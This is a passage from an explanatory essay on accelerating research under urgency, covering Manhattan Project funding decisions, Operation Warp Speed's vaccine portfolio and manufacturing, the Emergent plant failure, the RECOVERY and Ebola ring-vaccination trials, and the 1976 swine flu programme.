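to the overall chance of success. If the main approach has a 50 percent chance and an unrelated backup has a 30 percent chance, the backup adds 15 percentage points. When the main approach improves to 90 percent, the backup adds only 3. If the result is worth $100 million and finishing the backup costs $10 million, the funder should continue in the first case and stop in the second, even though the backup itself has not changed. The same reasoning can justify restarting an old approach when the leading one runs into trouble, as happened with thermal diffusion.

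### Why stopping is hard

The people who know most about an approach are usually the ones who want it to continue. In late 1942 a review committee under Warren Lewis of MIT visited the bomb project's laboratories. It recommended building only a small electromagnetic plant, although Ernest Lawrence, who ran that programme, had made an impassioned appeal. Conant objected that only the electromagnetic method could supply enriched uranium before its whole plant was running. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, Conant continued the argument into a second day and won a compromise, a plant able to produce 100 grams a day.

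Conant's persistence helped the project, because the electromagnetic plant later did the last step of enriching the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. But a funder can't tell in advance whether someone defending a struggling approach is stubborn or right. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge, which the project abandoned as unworkable, later became the preferred method for poorer countries. Cancelling it was still sensible, since the project needed a method that would work within a few years.

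A date fixed in advance makes it easier to stop funding an approach. Groves's timetable forced a comparison of all the methods at the same meetings, so the centrifuge had to compete with the alternatives for a place in the programme. OSRD's six-month contracts also helped, because a project ended unless OSRD decided to continue it. A funder can also agree beforehand on the result each approach must show by a certain date, but it should be willing to change that test if another approach fails, since the remaining ones are then worth more.

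Stopping an approach is also easier when its staff have other work to move to. Oppenheimer could close much of the work on the plutonium gun in July 1944 because implosion urgently needed its scientists. He ended the purification work that only the gun required, but told Groves that for the next month the laboratory should be able to restart it with a delay of no more than a month. During that time the laboratory was not to lose any essential staff or equipment permanently, in case the measurements that had ruled out the gun proved wrong.

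## Operation Warp Speed: what was risked and what was not

Operation Warp Speed used parallel funding and at-risk spending for COVID-19 vaccines. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* (D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme cut vaccine development time from the typical ten years to ten months.

The programme started with nearly $10 billion. Thiagaraj and Schulman (2021), in *Operation Warp Speed and the COVID-19 Vaccine*, report that officials added $8 billion in late 2020 from the national stockpile of emergency supplies and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In an early draft of the 2025 paper, D'Souza and Snyder say that $6 billion of this had been meant for protective equipment and ventilators, so some of the money for faster vaccines came from other parts of the pandemic response. They also put the cost of the pandemic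 at $26 billion a day, which would make the whole $18 billion budget equal to about 17 hours of losses.

### How officials chose the vaccines

Two of the programme's leaders published its selection criteria in August 2020. Slaoui and Hepburn (2020), in *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines*, said that a candidate had to meet four conditions:

- It had strong results from animal studies or early human trials.
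- With government help, it could enter a large trial between July and November 2020 and show whether it worked by the end of 2020 or the first half of 2021.
- It used a technology suited to fast manufacturing, and its developer could show that it would reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.
- It belonged to one of four types that the leaders thought most likely to succeed.

All four types taught the immune system to recognise the coronavirus's spike protein. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that cells use to make the protein. Vector vaccines deliver such instructions inside a different virus that cannot reproduce, and protein vaccines contain the protein itself. The fourth type uses an engineered virus that can still reproduce but doesn't cause disease. Operation Warp Speed planned to fund two vaccines of each type, so that a problem with one technology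 would not stop the whole programme.

The deadlines strongly influenced which vaccines officials chose. They picked 14 of the more than 100 in development and planned to narrow these to about seven. A vaccine that needed another year in the laboratory could not qualify, however good it might eventually be. The deadlines also favoured newer technologies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that researchers could develop mRNA, vector and protein vaccines without growing the coronavirus, which saved time.

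This meant passing over some candidates that looked more likely to succeed. D'Souza and Snyder cite estimates for 20 leading vaccines, in which the top four each had a 29 percent chance of success and the best mRNA vaccine had a 22 percent chance. Three of the top four used killed coronavirus, a traditional method that was not among Warp Speed's four types. Speed was probably part of the reason for leaving them out. Doing so also made sense for a portfolio, because three vaccines made the same way were likely to fail together.

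The date for entering a large trial also let officials see which developers were falling behind long before any doses were due. Moderna and Pfizer started their large US trials on 27 July, AstraZeneca on 31 August and Johnson & Johnson on 22 September. Three of these four had US authorisation by March 2021. The other two developers in the programme, Novavax and the partnership of Sanofi and GSK, still did not have it by February 2022.

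The published criteria may make the process look more orderly than it was. The government had announced agreements for all six vaccines before the criteria were published, and had made its first payments for the Johnson & Johnson and Moderna vaccines before Warp Speed began. Officials also bent the criteria, or at least interpreted them loosely. In August, Sanofi and GSK were still finishing animal studies. They planned to start their first human trial in September and be well into a large trial by the end of the year, which left almost no time for delays.

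### Overlapping the trials

Vaccine trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 looks for safety problems in fewer than 100 healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests the vaccine on dozens to hundreds of people, and phase 3 usually on hundreds to thousands. Companies normally finish most of one phase before they start the next, partly because each phase costs more than the last and a bad result lets them stop before paying for the rest.

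Warp Speed's companies saved time at almost every step:

1. At least half of them began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on results from earlier vaccines made with the same technology. One company already had more than ten animal safety studies of its technology.
2. With government money, they could prepare sites for phase 3 while they were still applying for permission to start phase 1.
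3. Some combined phases 1 and 2 in a single trial.
4. They shortened the reviews between phases. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months on its phase 2 results before starting phase 3. This time it took three weeks.
5. Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before phase 1 was complete. Early volunteers were still reporting to researchers while thousands of new ones joined.

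Moderna went from its first human trial to phase 3 in 19 weeks, and Johnson & Johnson did it in less than nine. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the same step took 12 months, which was considered fast.

Most of these changes put money at risk. If phase 1 had revealed a serious problem, the preparations for phase 3 would have been wasted. Volunteers also took on some extra risk, because they joined large trials when researchers had followed the earliest participants for only a few months. But all six companies collected safety and immune-response results from a small group before starting large trials.

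One shortcut may have reduced the vaccine supply. A company told GAO that it had no time to find the lowest dose that worked, so it chose the tolerable dose most likely to work. If half that dose would have been enough, the same material could have protected twice as many people. The company was still probably right, because too low a dose could have ruined its phase 3 trial.

### Building factories before the results

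A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a large factory. Warp Speed paid companies to start building while their vaccines were still in animal studies or early human trials. The money paid for buildings, equipment, raw materials and staff, so that production lines would be running and ready for inspection when the trials ended.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the vaccine's chance of success, p. Building early wastes the cost of the factory if the vaccine fails, and saves time if it succeeds. A funder should therefore build early when

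months saved × value of a month > cost of the factory × (1 − p)/p

Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and takes six months to build, and the vaccine has a 25 percent chance of success. Building early is worthwhile if each month saved is worth more than $500 million. Few companies earn that much a month from a vaccine, so in normal times they are right to wait. During the pandemic, the public gained far more than that from each month saved, so the government had to pay.

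Officials committed large sums, most of them early. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay $1.6 billion for Novavax to make 100 million doses and about $2 billion for the Sanofi and GSK vaccine, which no human volunteer had yet received. It promised Moderna up to $955 million for development and then, two weeks after the company's phase 3 trial began, up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took on more of the risk itself, because its first contract offered up to $1.95 billion for 100 million doses that it would deliver only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

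Officials also paid for supplies that any successful vaccine would need. They spent $347 million to expand vial production at two companies and $138 million on prefilled syringes. These purchases were less risky than building a factory for a single vaccine. HHS also planned to limit its risk by using any spare factory space for whichever vaccines succeeded, where the technology allowed.

Money could not fix every shortage. One plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The government used emergency powers to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. It also helped foreign technicians get visas and lent 16 military staff to two plants for quality control.

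Production still fell behind the most optimistic forecasts. The government aimed to have the first doses by January 2021, and Slaoui and Hepburn gave mid-2021 as the target for as many as 300 million. By the end of January, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver by the end of March. But without at-risk manufacturing, many of the factories would only just have been starting up.

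### Were the inexperienced companies weaker teams?

The table below lists the six vaccines in the programme and a seventh, from Merck and the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI). The government funded the seventh separately through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which also paid most of Warp Speed's costs. The sums come from the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021), and the later outcomes from its *The U.S. Government's Role in Domestic and Global COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (2022).

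| Developer | Type | Earlier licensed vaccines | Federal money by March 2021 | Result in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | Pfizer yes, BioNTech none | $6.0 billion | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | None | $5.9 billion | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Vector | Yes, including an Ebola vaccine approved in Europe | $1.5 billion | Authorised February 2021 |
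| AstraZeneca and Oxford | Vector | AstraZeneca yes | $1.2 billion | Not authorised as of February 2022 |
| Novavax | Protein | None | $1.6 billion | Not authorised as of February 2022 |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | Yes, including a Sanofi flu vaccine made the same way | $2.1 billion | Not authorised as of February 2022 |
| Merck and IAVI | Vector | Merck yes, IAVI none | $38 million | Dropped January 2021 |

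The larger sums for Pfizer and Moderna partly reflect their success, because the government kept ordering more of their doses. It had committed about $4.9 billion to the three Warp Speed vaccines that remained unauthorised, or more than a quarter of the total for the six. Not all of that was wasted, since other countries used AstraZeneca's vaccine widely, for example.

A funder who judged the companies by their records would have ranked Moderna near the bottom. It had never brought a product to market, and no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine. Some experts put its chances close to zero. Yet Moderna began its first human trial in March 2020 and finished a week behind Pfizer. Sanofi and GSK, two of the world's most experienced vaccine makers, used a proven method but were still in early trials a year later.

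Moderna was inexperienced but not a weaker team. It had worked on mRNA for years, and a new mRNA vaccine mainly needs a new genetic sequence. It also had a lot of help with the steps that were new to it. Government scientists developed the vaccine jointly with the company, and BARDA supported its large trial and its manufacturing. BioNTech was also new to the market, but it partnered with Pfizer to run large trials and produce the vaccine.

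Novavax's inexperience seems to have hurt its manufacturing more than its vaccine design. Early results suggested that its vaccine was about 96 percent effective, as good as the mRNA vaccines. But in February 2021 the company told GAO that it still had not finished scaling up its manufacturing process and proving that the process worked reliably.

These seven cases are too few to show whether experience helps. One of the two developers with no licensed vaccine, Moderna, won US authorisation by February 2022, compared with two of the five that included an experienced company. The type of vaccine may have mattered more, since both mRNA vaccines succeeded quickly. Officials had also screened out dozens of other candidates, so Moderna's success is weak evidence of how the average newcomer would do. Still, the comparison suggests that a funder should judge a team on each step the project needs,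 and find a partner for the steps the team can't do well.

### What officials relaxed and what they kept

In *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Simunaci reports Slaoui as saying that planners had worked out which parts of vaccine development they could speed up and which they shouldn't. They were most willing to spend more, relax the order of the steps and risk making doses that nobody could use. They also accepted shorter reviews between phases and, in some cases, animal studies that did not meet the formal standards for laboratory records.

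Operation Warp Speed kept the large randomised trials and made them larger than usual. Each was to have 30,000 to 50,000 participants, and Johnson & Johnson planned for up to 60,000. The companies agreed to measure results the same way so that regulators could compare the vaccines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, still reviewed the results before anyone outside a trial received a dose. Both vaccines authorised in December 2020 were about 95 percent effective.

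The large trials also saved time, because when more people take part, enough of them catch the disease sooner to give an answer. A funder might therefore look for other places where more money would buy both better evidence and a faster result.

The FDA acted on less follow-up than usual. Researchers had tracked half of the participants for at least two months after their second dose, whereas a full licence normally requires at least six months. GAO reports that most side effects appear within six weeks, so the risk was limited.

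Even a longer trial of the same size would probably have missed very rare side effects. By January 2021 doctors had reported severe allergic reactions at a rate of about 11 per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine. At that rate, a trial that gives two doses to 15,000 people would have an average of a third of one case. Only a much larger trial, or monitoring after the vaccine is in general use, can find a reaction that rare.

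### The Emergent plant

The programme's worst failure was at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer. In May 2020 the government awarded Emergent $628 million, mainly to reserve space for making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. By August 2022, wasted doses had reached 525 million.

The government had been warned about the plant. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by Democratic majority staff of the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reconstructs the events from company and government documents. In April, before the award, BARDA found "substantial evidence" that the plant was breaking manufacturing rules. That month FDA inspectors found untrained employees and weak protection against contamination. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready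 for commercial production, and the company's head of manufacturing was privately warning colleagues about its quality systems.

Emergent began making AstraZeneca's vaccine in late July anyway. It hired many temporary workers with little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November it lost seven batches to microbes, and AstraZeneca's investigators partly blamed poor cleaning. In March 2021 Emergent discovered that it had contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with AstraZeneca's. The government then stopped production from April to July.

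The FDA eventually released more than 180 million doses that the plant had made before the shutdown, but that was less than 40 percent of the total. Another 225 million doses made after the restart also had to be thrown away. The government had paid Emergent $330 million by the time it cancelled the contract in November 2021.

House investigators had a political interest in blaming the previous administration, but the inspection records and emails quoted in their report are hard to dismiss. The documents also show that, just before an FDA visit, Emergent staff removed labels marking suspect batches, so some of the blame lies with deception that a funder could easily have missed.

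Inspectors had found the main problems within weeks, before the award, so more vetting would not have prevented the failure. Their findings seem to have gone no further. Robert Kadlec, the senior official responsible for BARDA, later said nobody had told him about them before the contract, according to the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). A fast programme needs a rule that sends serious warnings straight to someone who can delay the payment or attach conditions to it.

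Officials may have felt they had little choice, since most of the world's vaccine factories were already busy. But they could have paid for several weeks of cleaning and training before the first batch, which would have delayed production less than the later shutdown did. They could also have made the two vaccines in separate buildings, since Warp Speed had chosen different vaccines so that they would not fail together.

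Americans still had vaccines despite the failure, because Pfizer and Moderna made theirs elsewhere. People in countries still short of doses probably lost more than Americans did.

### Can other programmes copy it?

The speed of the vaccines has led to many proposals for a new Warp Speed. Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) reports that D'Souza and colleagues would consider one for removing carbon from the atmosphere and would use parts of the model for Alzheimer's disease. Kendall Hoyt, a co-author, thinks such a mission can be useful when a technological problem is urgent and markets won't solve it. Two other co-authors work at the Institute for Progress, whose guide *How to Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* acknowledges that the model is not a universal solution.

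Hoyt's test identifies problems worth a large effort, but it does not show that the effort will succeed. Warp Speed had at least three advantages that another programme might lack.

Earlier research mattered most. Scientists had studied a related coronavirus after the SARS epidemic of 2002–04 and had worked on mRNA for decades. Slaoui and Hepburn said they had based their targets on this knowledge. Gross and Sampat also think it was crucial, and they compare China's publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to Britain's gift of radar technology in 1940, both of which gave researchers a starting point they could not have bought.

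Warp Speed also had a clear and quick test of success. Researchers gave half the volunteers a vaccine and counted how many people in each group fell ill. This was quick because the virus was spreading widely. If 1 percent of unvaccinated volunteers catch a disease in two months, a group of 15,000 will have 150 cases. If the disease spreads a tenth as fast, it takes 20 months to reach 150 cases. A treatment to prevent Alzheimer's would take much longer to test because the disease develops over many years.

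Finally, the government promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses, so companies knew that a successful vaccine would sell. This is the easiest advantage to copy, since a funder with enough money can sign a purchase contract in weeks. It is probably also what a carbon-removal programme needs most, because few customers will pay for carbon removal today.

A funder can quickly create a buyer and sometimes design a better test, but it cannot get ten years of missing basic science done in one year. Without that science, factories built before a product is proven to work would mostly stand empty. The money would be better spent on research that makes a fast programme possible later.

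Warp Speed's approach also had a political drawback. *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the programme's leaders suspended or ignored some of the government's normal procedures. D'Souza and Snyder warn that it spent money with fewer of the usual protections against waste and fraud. They would reserve the full model for emergencies such as wars and pandemics, and they doubt that Alzheimer's justifies giving up those protections. They still think a funder could back more approaches to Alzheimer's at once and promise to pay for results.

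### What the wider research effort missed

Warp Speed concentrated on a few products, and Gross and Sampat argue that the American research response as a whole was too narrow. By April 2021, BARDA's pandemic contracts totaled $26.5 billion, about three-quarters of it for vaccines. Nobody was responsible for finding gaps in the overall effort. As far as Gross and Sampat could tell, no agency was deciding which questions about masks, school reopening, lockdowns or the spread of the virus most needed an answer.

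Scientists around the world had written more than 130,000 papers on COVID-19 by then, mostly on topics they chose themselves, but officials often had to make decisions from scattered and imperfect studies. Gross and Sampat think an agency like OSRD, which could assign questions to researchers and turn the answers into advice, would have helped in the early months of the pandemic.

Warp Speed was not necessarily the right programme for this work. Its leaders could move quickly partly because they had so few products to manage, and a second programme could have handled the other questions. Gross and Sampat had few internal records to work from, so they may have missed some coordination. But their criticism is persuasive on timing. Most Americans could not get a vaccine until the spring of 2021, and a good study of masks or classrooms could have helped them a year earlier at a tiny fraction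 of the cost.

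## Deciding what standard of evidence to keep

In the first months of the pandemic, researchers set up hundreds of trials of COVID-19 treatments. Most could never have shown whether a treatment worked, because they enrolled too few patients, had no proper comparison group or never got going. The trial that first found a drug to reduce deaths from COVID-19 was one of the largest, and it took three months, so stricter studies don't always take too long for a funder in a hurry.

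### A large trial in three months

Britain's RECOVERY trial compared several existing drugs with usual hospital care. According to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*, the Oxford team wrote the protocol in two days and enrolled the first patient nine days after its first meeting. A computer assigned treatments to patients at random. With enough patients, this makes the groups alike in age, health and everything else, so a large difference in deaths probably comes from the drug. By 8 June 2020 the team had enrolled 11,303 patients in 176 hospitals.

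Dexamethasone, an old and cheap steroid, was the drug that worked. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) note that many guidelines had advised against steroids for COVID-19, while doctors in some places were giving them to as many as half of their patients. The trial compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care.

| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
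|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight people treated. Among those who needed no oxygen, a slightly higher share died with the drug than without it. That difference may be due to chance, but doctors had no reason to give these patients the drug. A smaller trial could not have shown that the drug's effect differed between the two groups.

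The team announced the result on 16 June, eight days after it stopped enrolling patients for this comparison. It had announced eleven days earlier that hydroxychloroquine did not help, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*.

RECOVERY was fast partly because its designers dropped requirements common in many trials. Doctors and patients knew who was getting which drug. This can bias results when patients report how they feel, but it matters much less when the main outcome is death. The team took no extra blood samples, asked hospitals for a single follow-up form and got much of its other data from routine health records. Enrolling a patient took about five minutes once the patient had agreed. BioPharma Dive reports that the protocol began at 22 pages and grew to 33, still less than a tenth as long as the one for an NIH trial of the antiviral remdesivir.

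The team also spent less time waiting for reviews. Oxford Population Health, which helped run the trial, says ethics committees and regulators made their decisions without the usual queue. The committee that monitored the data met every two weeks instead of every six to twelve months. Oxford Population Health says the reviews were still thorough, though it was describing its own trial.

Testing several drugs in one trial took less time and required fewer patients. Suppose a funder wants to test four drugs on 2,000 patients each. Four separate trials with equal comparison groups would need 16,000 patients. A single trial with a shared comparison group of 4,000 would need 12,000, and it would compare each drug against a larger group.

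A simple protocol also allowed hospitals with little research experience to contribute, and some became the trial's best recruiters. These hospitals could not have designed or run such a trial themselves, but a strong central team had made their part easy to do and hard to get wrong.

Other countries could not have copied all of this. Britain already had a national network of research nurses, and its chief medical officers wrote to doctors urging them to enrol patients. But a large, simple trial does not need a single national health service. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran a similar trial, Solidarity, which was slower than RECOVERY but had enrolled more than 14,000 patients in over 30 countries by January 2021.

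Some researchers have questioned how far to rely on one trial. A French study, *Association of early dexamethasone therapy with mortality in critically Ill COVID-19 patients*, points out that six other randomised trials found no difference in deaths with steroids, and that the favourable pooled result depended heavily on RECOVERY. But researchers stopped testing steroids once RECOVERY had reported, and smaller trials could easily have missed a benefit of this size.

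### Hundreds of small trials

*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues, 2022) examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. It assessed whether each trial avoided repeating an earlier one, was well designed and could recruit the patients it needed. Of the 194 trials that could be judged on all three criteria, only 30 percent passed. The test was too strict in requiring blinding, and RECOVERY itself would have failed for that reason. It was also too lenient about size, because a trial could pass without planning to enrol enough patients to detect a realistic benefit, and half of the 500 trials planned to enrol 180 people or fewer.

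Such numbers are far too small to measure an effect on deaths. According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, if 20 percent of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter. The median planned treatment group in the trials it reviewed was 134 patients.

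Small trials also produce misleading successes. The table below shows what would happen if trials of different sizes tested a drug as effective as dexamethasone was across all RECOVERY patients. The last column assumes that one in ten drugs tested is this effective, that the others do nothing, and that each useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work by luck.

| Patients on the drug and on usual care | Chance of showing a clear benefit | Share of apparent successes that are real |
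|---|---|---|
| 134 and 134 | 8% | 26% |
| 906 and 906 | 28% | 56% |
| 2,104 and 4,321, as in RECOVERY | 69% | 75% |

With the smallest trials, about three-quarters of the drugs that appeared to work would be useless. More than a quarter of such trials of the good drug would also show more deaths on it than on usual care, which might lead doctors to abandon it.

The small trials were also slow. *External control arms* cites a survey of 516 randomised trials registered in the first 100 days of 2020. By mid-October, four months after RECOVERY's dexamethasone result, only about 10 percent had reported results and 30 percent had not begun recruiting. Falling case numbers stopped some, but many were competing for the same patients. Fifty trials of 200 people each would need as many patients as RECOVERY enrolled in two months.

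Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, described the situation in the United States as "starvation in the midst of plenty". In Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force ‘Soul Searching’ Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*, she said that major medical centres were competing for patients while sick people elsewhere had no trial to join. She estimated that about 6 percent of trial arms (the groups of patients receiving each treatment) would produce useful data. In 2021, she and her FDA colleague Kevin Bugin published a count showing that only about 5 percent of arms were both randomised and large enough to be informative.

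The early American trials produced weak evidence mostly because they were poorly coordinated. Sacks and North (2021) found that many were too small to detect an important reduction in deaths. If the trials of each class of treatment had been combined into one, each combined trial would have had a better than 98 percent chance of detecting that reduction. A funder could therefore have obtained much better evidence from the same patients by paying hospitals to join a common trial.

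Some researchers defend small trials because others can pool the results later. One of them, Atle Fretheim, asked in a discussion of a Danish face mask trial whether some trial evidence isn't better than none. *Much ado about something* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2021) was a reply to him. The argument is reasonable for a question that nobody is likely to study on a larger scale, but much weaker when a large trial could enrol the same patients. Pooling also works best when trials measure the same things, and Hutchinson and colleagues found many trials whose main outcomes differed only slightly, for example time to death instead of the death rate.

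On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation that let doctors give hydroxychloroquine to hospital patients with COVID-19 before anyone had good evidence that it worked. The agency withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, ten days after the RECOVERY trial reported no benefit. In the meantime, the authorisation gave doctors a reason to prescribe an ineffective drug and made it reasonable for patients to avoid trials in which they might not get it.

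### Ebola vaccines in a shrinking epidemic

The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was a harder test because it was ending when the vaccine trials began. Researchers tested vaccines in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone in 2015, but only the Guinea trial produced evidence on whether a vaccine prevented the disease.

The Ebola vaccine trial focused on people at high risk. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a case, the team listed everyone who had been in contact with the patient, along with those people's contacts and neighbours. Each group, called a ring, had about 80 people. The team then randomly assigned rings to get the vaccine immediately or 21 days later. About 0.13 percent of the population caught Ebola in the three worst-hit countries, compared with 0.9 percent in the rings. Because the rate in the rings was about seven times as high, the team could get an answer with far fewer people.

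*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports the final results. The researchers counted only cases that began at least ten days after randomisation, because earlier patients had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could protect them.

| | Immediate vaccination | Delayed vaccination |
|---|---|---|
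| Rings | 51 | 47 |
| Eligible people | 3,232 | 3,096 |
| Cases in the first ten days, all eligible people | 20 | 21 |
| Later cases counted in the main comparison | 0 | 16 |
| Rings with such later cases | 0 | 7 |

The main comparison gave an efficacy of 100 percent, with an uncertainty range of 69 to 100 percent. The two sets of rings had similar numbers of early cases, which suggests that they faced about the same risk.

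The dispute is about how strong the evidence from sixteen cases is. People in the same ring can infect each other, so the number of affected rings matters more than the number of cases. If the vaccine did nothing, the chance that all seven affected rings would be in the delayed group is about 1 in 220. But the main comparison was between people who had agreed to immediate vaccination and everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who never agreed to take part. People who refuse a vaccine may differ in other ways that affect their risk. Counting only people in the delayed rings who agreed on the first day leaves ten cases in four rings, and the chance that all four would be in the delayed group if the vaccine did nothing is about 1 in 20.

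The trial also stopped randomising earlier than planned. In July 2015 its safety board recommended vaccinating all new rings immediately. An early analysis had found no cases among vaccinated people after ten days, although the result did not reach the statistical threshold the researchers set in advance. The board also thought there would be few new rings to study. A commentator in The Conversation's *News about the success of a new Ebola vaccine* said it was possible but unlikely that the vaccine gave no protection, and warned that researchers would probably never get more data.

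A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2017 and concluded that the vaccine "most likely provides some protection" but that the size of the effect remained uncertain (quoted in Lévy, Lane and colleagues, 2018, *Prevention of Ebola virus disease through vaccination*). That was enough for many decisions, because a doctor about to treat Ebola patients doesn't need to know whether a vaccine is 70 or 100 percent effective. Health workers gave the vaccine to more than 3,000 people during a 2018 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CDC's *GRADE* records that American advisers recommended it in February 2020 for adults whose work might expose them to the virus.

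The Liberian trial gave 1,500 adults one of two vaccines or a placebo. After a month, 84 percent of those who got the vaccine used in Guinea had antibodies to the Ebola virus, compared with 3 percent in the placebo group. The Sierra Leone trial enrolled more than 8,000 health and other front-line workers. Both trials provided useful information on safety, but neither could show whether vaccination protected people, because the epidemic was fading and too few of them caught Ebola. The antibody results could not show this either, since nobody knew what level, if any, was enough to prevent the disease.

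Looser designs would not have helped these trials much. A study without a comparison group would have had just as few cases, and researchers could not have told whether the vaccine or the end of the epidemic was the reason. An earlier start would have helped much more. Even in Guinea, the team formed no ring around 281 of the 476 cases during the trial, mostly because its staff were still in training in March and April. A funder that expects an emergency can pay for protocols, approvals and training in advance.

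### Whether to randomise during an epidemic

The strongest objection to randomising is that it withholds something that might save lives. Ebola killed a large share of those who caught it, and there was no licensed vaccine or treatment. In Guinea, according to *The ring vaccination trial*, officials and outside advisers found a placebo group unacceptable because it would leave people at high risk unprotected while a promising vaccine was available. The delayed rings were a compromise that let everyone eligible have the vaccine within three weeks and gave the researchers a comparison group for those weeks.

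People who hear that foreigners are giving an experimental vaccine to some families but not others may also lose trust and stop cooperating with the whole outbreak response. Lévy and colleagues report that Ghana suspended two Ebola vaccine trials because of hostile rumours. But those rumours were about vaccine trials in general, and giving everyone an unproven vaccine could cause just as much distrust if the vaccine failed.

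The case for randomising is that nobody knows beforehand which group will do better. Of the first four drugs tested in the RECOVERY trial, only dexamethasone reduced deaths. Supplies of a new vaccine or drug are also usually short, so some people must wait regardless, and a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways of choosing who waits. Britain's chief medical officers told doctors that using an unproven treatment outside a trial, when the patient could have joined one, was "a wasted opportunity" to help others.

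If the 4,321 patients on usual care in RECOVERY had all received dexamethasone, about 120 fewer of them might have died. Doctors could prevent as many deaths by treating the next 4,321 similar patients, and without a trial many doctors would have kept following guidelines that advised against the drug. The case for a comparison group is weaker when few patients remain to benefit from the answer, as near the end of an outbreak, or when a treatment's effect is so large that doctors can see it without one.

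Researchers should also choose a design that keeps the sacrifice small. They can compare immediate with delayed treatment, assign more patients to the treatment than to the alternative, or stop the trial as soon as the evidence is strong. But stopping early can leave the result open to dispute, as happened with the Guinea trial. If the result will guide decisions for years, a few more weeks of randomisation may be worthwhile.

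### How long to watch for side effects

A vaccine that works may still have side effects that take time to appear. In October 2020 the FDA required COVID-19 vaccine trials to follow at least half of their participants for two months before it would grant emergency authorisation. It also wanted each vaccine to be at least 50 percent effective. The law allowed the agency to authorise a product that "may be effective", but the FDA asked for more because enormous numbers of healthy people would take these vaccines.

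Woodcock has described the choice as a dilemma between certainty and the danger of the disease, according to RAPS. A patient who is likely to die within days may reasonably take a drug with little evidence behind it. A healthy 30-year-old has less to gain from a vaccine and more to lose, so the vaccine may need more evidence.

The two-month rule delayed Pfizer's application by at most eleven days. The company announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up. It kept making doses while it waited, which made the delay matter even less. Waiting for the usual six months would have delayed vaccination well into 2021.

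The 1976 swine flu programme gave American health officials reason to be careful about mass vaccination. Early that year a new strain of swine flu infected as many as 230 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. Vaccinations began on 1 October. By mid-December more than 40 million people had been vaccinated, and doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and sometimes death. The government stopped the programme on 16 December, and the pandemic never came. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all.

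Like the allergic reactions to the Pfizer vaccine, this side effect was too rare for a trial to catch reliably. A trial with 15,000 vaccinated people would have had only a 14 percent chance of including a case. The side effect was also too rare to make vaccination a mistake if the danger of a pandemic had been real. Suppose a pandemic would have killed one person in 1,000 and the vaccine would have prevented every death. Vaccination would then have been worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 1 percent, even counting each case of Guillain-Barré as a death.

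The more serious mistake was to go ahead without reconsidering that chance. By October, months had passed with no sign that the virus was spreading beyond Fort Dix. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for an outbreak. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who later reviewed the programme for the government, criticised officials for treating making the vaccine and using it as a single decision. Supporters of immediate vaccination had argued that flu might spread faster than health workers could vaccinate people. This was a fair point in March, but it became less convincing with each month without an outbreak.

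Operation Warp Speed paid for vaccine doses before the trials ended but gave them to the public only afterwards. Other funders can also prepare quickly to use a result while still waiting for evidence before anyone relies on it.

### What racing does to researchers

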